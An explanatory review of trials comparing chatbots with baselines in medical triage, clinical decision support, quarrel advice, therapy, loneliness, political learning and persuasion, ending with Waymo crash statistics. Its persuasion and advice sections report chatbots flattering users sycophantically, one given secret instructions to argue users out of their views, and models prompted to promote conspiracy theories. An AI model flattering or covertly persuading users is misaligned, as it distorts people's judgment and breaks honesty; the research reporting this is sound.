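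Simulated users were a poor substitute for people. When GPT-4o played the patient, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition, a far higher share than among the real participants. The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

### Objections to the trial

The participants were acting, without real pain or fear, and earned £2.25 for taking part, so some may not have tried very hard. The same is true of the control group, so this affects the comparison less. Acting could still have put the chatbots at a disadvantage, because a real patient can answer a follow-up question about how the pain feels, while a participant can only reread the written scenario. But the scenario also put everything needed for the right answer into words, which real patients don't have done for them.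 It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Untrained people are the right sample for measuring how chatbots affect the public, because most real users have had no training. Critics have still objected that nobody taught the participants to use a chatbot for health questions. Training might help, though there is little evidence yet. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. People who saw the animation were less willing to use ChatGPT in riskier situations than people who saw the images (2.42 against 2.69 on a five-point scale). The trial measured people's intentions, and its main results don't show whether anyone got better answers.

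The trial also had no group assigned to use neither AI nor search. Some people in the control group relied on what they already knew, but they chose to, and they may have been the ones who recognised the symptoms. So the website's claim about people's "own judgment" goes beyond the data. Chatbots presumably help people choose an action about as much as searching does, but the trial didn't measure whether searching helps, so both may be useless.

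*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and randomly gave them either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, the researchers also planned to compare the results with each person's unaided first guess, with the model alone and with doctors. The trial would cover nearly every baseline in this debate and may settle it. It is complete, but its results do not appear to be public.

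### Newer products and real patients

The Oxford trial's most obvious weakness is that it used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers soon tested it on 60 detailed cases from 21 fields of medicine (Dennstädt, *ChatGPT Health*). According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in borderline cases its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

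These error rates are worrying in absolute terms, but they have no baseline, because nobody seems to have given the same 60 cases to people with a search engine. In the Oxford trial, people in every group, including those without AI, tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The test also had no users, so it leaves out both steps where information was lost in the Oxford trial.

Google has run larger and more realistic studies with other baselines. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two groups got versions designed for the task, and the control group got a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the specialised versions as more comprehensive and about as safe, and the people who used them more often felt prepared. These results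 help Google choose between chatbots, but they can't show whether any of them works better than writing down questions on paper, because every group had AI.

In another Google study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched. The doctors never stopped a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 4%. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a nurse or a paper form would have collected the same history.

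Patients can also serve as their own baseline. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that compared people's intentions before using an AI symptom checker with their intentions and actions afterwards. People became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The first intention is a good estimate of the counterfactual for people who would have acted on it straight away. It is too pessimistic for people who would have searched the web or phoned a relative first, so the comparison credits the symptom checker with improvements they would have made anyway.

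None of these newer studies compares people using a current chatbot with people using their normal methods, so we don't know whether the Oxford result holds for the models of late 2026. Chatbots might help more if they asked for missing details, as a doctor would. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued such questions about their own health problems even when the answer came several turns later. The questions might recover some of the information that users leave out, but they would do less for users who ignore a correct suggestion.

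### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Early studies found that AI did little to improve doctors' diagnoses, even though doctors know better than the public what to report to a model and how to judge its answer. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, cited by Bean and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Bean and colleagues also describe two studies in which the AI alone did better than doctors with or without it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis problems than doctors without one.

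These results are now dated, and some later ones are much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the control group. This shows that people can pass on a model's knowledge, at least when the case is already written down in medical language and the user has several years of training. Students also have more to gain than specialists, who would already know many of these answers.

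A hospital considering buying an AI for its doctors should compare doctors who have the AI with doctors who have their usual references. The AI's score without a doctor matters if someone proposes letting it decide alone or wants to know how much improvement is still possible.

In most of these studies, the AI in the "AI alone" condition still relies on the work of a person who has already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written everything up. It would probably score lower if it had to start from a patient's first message, as the Oxford conversations suggest.

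### The Penda Health clinics

The best evidence on AI in real consultations comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In early 2025 Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks their notes as they type but leaves every decision to them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

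*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the AI tool to half of the officers in each clinic, so the study compared colleagues in the same clinic. After some staff left, 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. A panel of 108 doctors then rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing about the AI.

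| Type of error | Visits without AI | Visits with AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

(The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.)

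The abstract reports relative reductions, which don't show how high the error rates are. Raters judged that about half of the visits with the AI still had a treatment error. The clinics would fail an absolute standard with or without the tool, but the comparison supports keeping it.

The effect on care may have been smaller than the table suggests. The raters saw only the notes, and officers with AI wrote longer ones. If an officer asked about a symptom but didn't write it down, the raters could count it as an error, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The raters also agreed with each other only modestly, though that would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create a false one.

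Penda also gave officers a lot of encouragement to use the tool. In the first month, when officers had training but no further encouragement, diagnostic errors fell by 6.4% and treatment errors by 4.3%, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers who had it, and showed them how they ranked against their peers in dealing with red warnings. The larger reductions in the table come from after these changes. Coaching and rankings might have improved care without any AI, and a third group with coaching alone would have shown by how much.

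About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care, because patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who got only appropriate ones.

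The study was unusual in that the AI also ran silently for the officers without access, recording what it would have shown them. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after a visit in which the hidden tool had raised several red warnings. The record does not show whether the officer would have acted on those warnings or whether the patient would have lived. An infant in the AI group also died, early in the study, when warnings did not appear reliably.

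OpenAI paid for this study and took part in the analysis. A mostly different team later ran a trial in the same network to test whether patients did better, which is a harder question. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

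Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw and adjusted results favour different groups, probably because the groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

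The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. When treatment fails in only 2% of patients, even a perfect tool can prevent at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial had fewer than 5,000 patients per group. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% (80% power at the two-sided 5% level) would require about 11,000 per group, and more after accounting for each officer treating many patients.

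In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI again recorded better decisions than those without it. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives this result in its headline but reports the patients' outcomes only in the text below.

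The officers also often did not follow good advice, as the Oxford participants had not, and a better model would not fix this by itself. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

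A report carried by Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, with the AI checking her work, sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Otherwise, she said, "That child would have just gone home." She may well be right, but this benefit could easily not be reflected in the trial's main outcome. A missed heart defect can take much longer than 14 days to cause visible problems, so this child might have counted as a success in either group. Still, one story can't show how often the tool helps, or how often it distracts an officer from something else.

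### When the alternative is a long wait

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Comparing a clinical officer and an AI with an experienced doctor would therefore say little about what most of Penda's patients could get. Agweyu and colleagues compared officers who had AI with officers who didn't, which is the choice the clinics actually face. They think the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards, because Penda already audits its care and gives staff regular feedback. (Whether a low local standard is a fair baseline is a separate ethical question, as the HIV trials showed.)

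Shortages affect richer countries too. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), argues that people use chatbots because the health system is failing to see them, not simply because they like the technology. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench*, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

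If patients would otherwise wait several weeks for care, a trial needs to measure more than a single decision. In the Oxford trial, choosing a routine appointment earned full marks, whether a real patient would get one tomorrow or in two months. A more useful trial would follow people who are already on a waiting list. Researchers could randomly give half of them a chatbot, and everyone could still search the web. Everyone would also keep their place in the queue, so nobody would lose care by taking part. The researchers could then count how many people got worse, went to an emergency department or recovered without treatment.

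Even correct advice may have little value where patients have no clinician to see. An expert marker would approve of a chatbot telling someone to see a doctor today, but the patient may have no doctor within reach. A trial in this setting should measure what happens to patients, and the control group should keep whatever they have now, such as a pharmacist, a relative or a phone with a search engine. The Oxford result suggests that a chatbot may add nothing for people who already have a search engine. It might still help people who struggle to search or to read medical pages, but that would need a separate test.

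A lack of clinicians is only part of the problem. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system, according to research cited by Agweyu and colleagues. For those patients the baseline is poor care rather than no care, and a health ministry has other ways to improve it. Before it had a language model, Penda added simple decision trees for common conditions to its record system and ran other quality programmes alongside them. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, Korom and colleagues report. The decision trees covered far fewer problems than AI Consult does, and some of the improvement came from the other programmes. Still, a ministry whose clinics have neither tool should compare the AI with the decision trees as well as with doing nothing. The AI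 is cheap, at about four US cents per patient in the later trial, but that price excludes the computers, records and coaching around it.

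## Trials of chatbots as persuaders, informants and companions

People also ask chatbots about their quarrels, their loneliness and their politics. Doctors can usually agree on whether a patient got better, but it is harder to say whether someone is better off after deciding not to apologise to a sister or changing their mind about welfare payments. The researchers' choice of what to compare the chatbot with therefore matters even more.

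### Advice about quarrels

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that Tappin criticises, uses people as the baseline in its first part and another chatbot in its second.

In the first part, 11 models from 2025 or earlier answered 3,027 requests for personal advice and judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The baseline for the advice requests came from Reddit users and columnists, who endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time.

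The well-known result that chatbots affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to Stanford University (2026), it covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. The models' rate was 48 points above the human rate on the advice requests and 51 points above it on the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. The models therefore affirmed users about 87% of the time on the advice requests, more than twice as often as the humans did.

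The zero was built into the test. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, so a model could match the humans or look sycophantic, but it could never look too harsh. The rates for advice requests also leave out every answer that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For a typical model, only about 885 of the 3,027 answers counted. (The pattern held when the researchers counted the other answers too.)

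The second part was three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale, people who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people who got a non-sycophantic version (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26), and 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75). In the experiments where participants rated the replies, they also tended to trust the sycophantic ones more.

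The comparison chatbot was an unusual adviser. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The average ratings were roughly 5.2 with the sycophantic version and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The disapproval caused the whole difference if people would have rated themselves 5.2 after talking to nobody, and the flattery caused it if they would have rated themselves 4.2. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

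Cheng and colleagues answer some of these criticisms. They got similar results when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with the judgements of paid online workers. Their sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, so it did not exaggerate the behaviour. They acknowledge that the experiments lacked a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which would have made such a chatbot a poor control. A company choosing between a more and a less agreeable version of its chatbot has good reason to take these results seriously.

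None of this shows how a chatbot compares with a friend, but another of the experiments gives a hint. In it, 801 people read a reply to an imaginary dilemma, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. The sycophantic reply affected their judgement about equally whether or not they were told this. A flattering friend may therefore do as much damage as a flattering chatbot. If so, the comparison depends on how often friends flatter, which nobody measured. Researchers could compare the two by randomly assigning people with a recent quarrel to discuss it with a chatbot, with whoever they would normally confide in, or with no one.

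### Therapy and the waiting-list problem

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look better than it is. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, on people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Tappin reports that after four weeks symptoms of all three had improved significantly more with Therabot than in the control group, whose members got no treatment but knew they were on a waiting list for it.

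Critics objected that being on a waiting list may itself make people worse. It is stressful to know that help exists and that someone else is getting it. People who expect treatment soon may also put off looking for help elsewhere. If so, the trial measured two things at once:

measured effect = benefit of the chatbot + harm of being told to wait

Here both terms are relative to no contact. As an invented example, suppose 50% of people improve with a chatbot, 30% with no contact, 20% on a waiting list and 55% with a human therapist. The chatbot is then 30 percentage points better than the waiting list, 20 points better than no contact and 5 points worse than the therapist.

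Tappin writes that the Therabot trial's control group had no therapist, although the university's press release and the news coverage suggested that the chatbot rivalled human therapy. Comparing Therabot's effect with that of human therapy in other trials could mislead, because those trials had different patients and perhaps different control groups. A therapy tested against a waiting list and a chatbot tested against a support group could show very different effects even if they worked equally well.

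A waiting list is still better than no control group, because people tend to join such trials when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. It may be close to the right baseline for patients who face months of waiting for a therapist, although waiting for a chatbot in a trial isn't quite the same.

The most useful addition would be a third group with access to a cheap existing option, such as a support group or a digital programme without AI. A fourth group could chat with an ordinary chatbot about everyday things. If its members improved as much as Therabot's users, the benefit would probably come from having something to talk to rather than from experts' adaptation of the chatbot.

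### Company

Everyday chatbots have no obvious standard of care to be compared with, because a lonely person could spend the evening in many other ways. A set of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which Tappin describes, therefore used several baselines. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 as with the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups.

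In another experiment, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 every day for a week reported less loneliness on most days than people without that assignment. In a third experiment, talking to GPT-4 reduced loneliness compared with writing in a journal.

Tappin criticises some of the design and analysis, and notes that no group spent time with friends or family. The chatbot did only as well as a stranger, so it might well do worse than a friend. But friends are not always available, and for many lonely people the realistic alternative on many evenings is YouTube.

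A one-week trial would also miss any harm that takes longer to appear. Loneliness prompts people to contact others. If a chatbot relieves it just enough that they don't, it could help every evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year. GPT-3 is now very old, and newer chatbots may be better company, which could strengthen either effect.

### What people learn

Several trials have compared chatbots with search engines as sources of political facts. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but on most measures did about as well as people with Google.

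A larger British trial got a similar result. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 people research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine without AI. Everyone rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research, so the two topics they hadn't researched served as a further comparison.

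When people researched statements, the gap between their belief in true and false ones widened by 0.26 units (95% credible interval 0.19 to 0.32). This gain was 0.02 units larger with a chatbot than with a search engine (interval −0.09 to 0.13). There was no clear difference between the two, but a chatbot could still be anywhere from about a third less useful to 50% more useful than a search engine.

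Luettgau and colleagues add that this interval "fully encloses" a range of effects they had defined in advance as negligible. But an equivalence test requires the opposite, with the interval inside the negligible range. If the paper's wording is right, the trial found no difference but did not establish the equivalence its title suggests.

The chatbot users did save some time. They took 17.9 minutes on average and the search users 19.8.

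In follow-up trials with 1,711 people, some participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to flatter or persuade them. They ended up with much the same beliefs as those who used ordinary GPT-4o. This is surprising, given how persuasive chatbots are in other trials. People who set out to check facts may be harder to sway, or the instructions may have been weak.

Even compared with no help, a chatbot doesn't always do better. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026). One learned the actual past rate of inflation, another talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, a third did both and the last did neither. The conversation barely changed people's understanding of economic concepts, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed its main effect, which was to change how their expectations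 about inflation affected their spending. Most of those who talked to the AI asked about their household budgets, and it usually recommended cutting back.

Average gains can also hide what happens when the chatbot is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With AI available they hardly ever did, and they were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. The experiments cover only cases where the AI is wrong, which would be 10% of questions for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. They also had no group with a misleading web page, which might have fooled people just as well.

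Chatbots' results are more mixed when the comparison is with material written by experts. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with scientific information from bodies such as the World Health Organization. People's beliefs after using the chatbot were sometimes at least as accurate as after reading the scientific information, and sometimes less accurate. In another study, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did less to help people tell true headlines from false ones than fact-checks designed by researchers. Expert text is a demanding baseline because participants are given the right page, whereas people at home have to find it themselves and many would read something worse.

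### Persuasion compared with text and advertising

Chatbots can also set out to change people's minds. To do this on a large scale, they have to reach people as well as convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take both steps into account, which suggests a simple formula:

average shift = share of people who have the conversation × shift among those who do

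Most trials measure only the second term, because they pay people to have the conversation.

According to Tappin, chatbots are consistently more persuasive than no message, but their advantage over a written message is smaller, and perhaps very small. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI, and all four changed people's attitudes. But neither tailoring the message to the reader nor letting the reader reply was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

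Tappin calls the evidence on video mixed. In a 2025 trial in *Nature*, a chatbot conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes this as considerably more than a typical video advert achieves. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Earlier research had found no such advantage, so the newer models may be more persuasive.

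Even so, a campaign could show somebody a dozen 30-second adverts in six minutes, although the twelfth would probably add little. Far more people will also sit through one advert than will debate a chatbot. A chatbot that is four times as persuasive per person but reaches a tenth as many people changes fewer minds.

### Persuasion compared with skilled people

On average, AI was only about as persuasive as people in a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Newer models do better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. (Tappin is one of the authors.)

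In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group, in points | Extra shift with AI (95% interval) |
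|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

These are strong baselines. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research on them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

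The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This result matters little to a political campaign, which has no reason to slow its AI down. But it suggests that the AI's advantage comes from making more claims rather than from any special insight into people's minds.

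The rules slowed the humans down further by barring them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type before the other person had replied. Canvassing often happens face to face, where rapport may count for more, so AI might not have the same lead over an in-person canvasser.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. The claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is based on the ratio of these two effects. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The estimate of the difference, 14.7p, is much more precise (11.3p to 18.1p).

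The threefold ratio is between the increases in donations over the control group, whose members could donate too. It does not mean that AI raised three times as much money, either. If the control group had given 30p each, for example, people would have given about 51p each with AI and 37p with canvassers, so AI would have raised 1.4 times as much.

Most of the persuasion also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

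The harm persuasion does depends partly on whether its claims are true. In these trials, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell who was making things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The study had no comparison group that watched a conspiracy video or read a forum, where people might otherwise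 come across such theories.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change the views of people who haven't agreed to a debate. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly gave some users a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. These users had that version for eight weeks. The control group used the same chatbot without the instructions. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

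The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) for the campaign and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the conversation.

A large part of the reason is that the secret version had few chances to bring up basic income. It never mentioned the subject to 40 per cent of the people who used it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. Among people who did get the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The secret remarks were also short, at about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open version.

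The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes after it ended. Many people in the secret campaign's group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier, if ever. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 within three weeks. The open conversation's effect would presumably have faded too, so the true ratio is probably less than ten to one.

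The secret campaign could still have a larger overall effect, because a company can add a hidden instruction to every user's chatbot but can't make every user have a debate with it. If 2% of users had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, the average shift across all users would be 0.42 points, less than the 1 point from covert argument (if that 1 point is real). The two averages would be equal if about 5% of users had such a conversation. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

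A company that tried this might also lose customers. People with the secret version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they used it about as much as the control group used theirs. On the other hand, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

The ordinary chatbot was the right control for measuring the effect of the secret instructions. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one at all changes people's politics.

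| Outcome | Baseline | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right after a quarrel | A chatbot told to disapprove | Higher with a sycophantic chatbot |
| | A friend or spouse | Not tested |
| Symptoms of mental illness | A waiting list | Better with the chatbot, perhaps partly because waiting is harmful |
| | A human therapist | Not tested |
| Loneliness | YouTube, sitting alone or writing a journal | Lower with the chatbot |
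| | An anonymous stranger | About the same |
| | Friends or family | Not tested |
| Factual knowledge | No help | Better on crime and vaccines, little change on economics |
| | Web search without AI | About the same |
| | Expert-written material | Mixed |
| Opinions, after open persuasion | No persuasive message | Large shift |
| | A written message | Somewhat larger shift at most |
| | Campaign adverts | Larger shift in the newest trial, mixed before |
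| | Debaters and canvassers, by text | Larger shift, most of which fades within months |
| Opinions, after covert persuasion | The same chatbot without the instructions | Very small shift |

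## Crash records and incident counts from deployed systems

To study AI systems in everyday use, researchers take records such as crash reports, insurance claims and flagged conversations and look for a fair baseline to compare them with. These records cover far more use than any trial, so they can reveal rare harms. But because people aren't randomly assigned to use the AI, the two sides of the comparison may differ in ways unrelated to it.

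Driverless cars are the best-developed case. Their use is naturally measured in miles, American police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and since 2021 operators have had to report their own crashes to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But NHTSA doesn't ask for mileage, and only Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

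### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had on city streets, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
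| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

(The counts and intervals are worked out from the published percentages and differences, taking the human rate as exact.)

The top row is based on three crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of that row if it can't get the police report in time, and including two such crashes would lower the 95% figure to 91%.

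Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside study of Waymo's crash rate, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that were or might have been reportable to the police, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (risk ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

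Insurance claims are another source of data, since people can file them whether or not the police came. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Waymo said at the time that the bodily injury figure was based on two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 99% for the reduction. Liability claims also miss most crashes in which nobody blames the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes.

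*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which researchers can do even when a company publishes no mileage. However, a crash type can make up a larger share of the mix while happening less often per mile. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of human drivers', yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate for other injury crashes is even further below the human rate.

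### How researchers build the human rate

Human drivers usually don't report minor crashes such as a scraped bumper, but Waymo has had to. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo therefore divides the police-recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises the human baseline by 47%. The correction for minor damage is larger and less certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5 or 3.3.

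Teoh and colleagues adjusted the crash count for automated vehicles instead of the human baseline. They read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. The 1,692 reports described 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads under automation. The team judged that 22% of those 736 were or might be worth reporting to the police.

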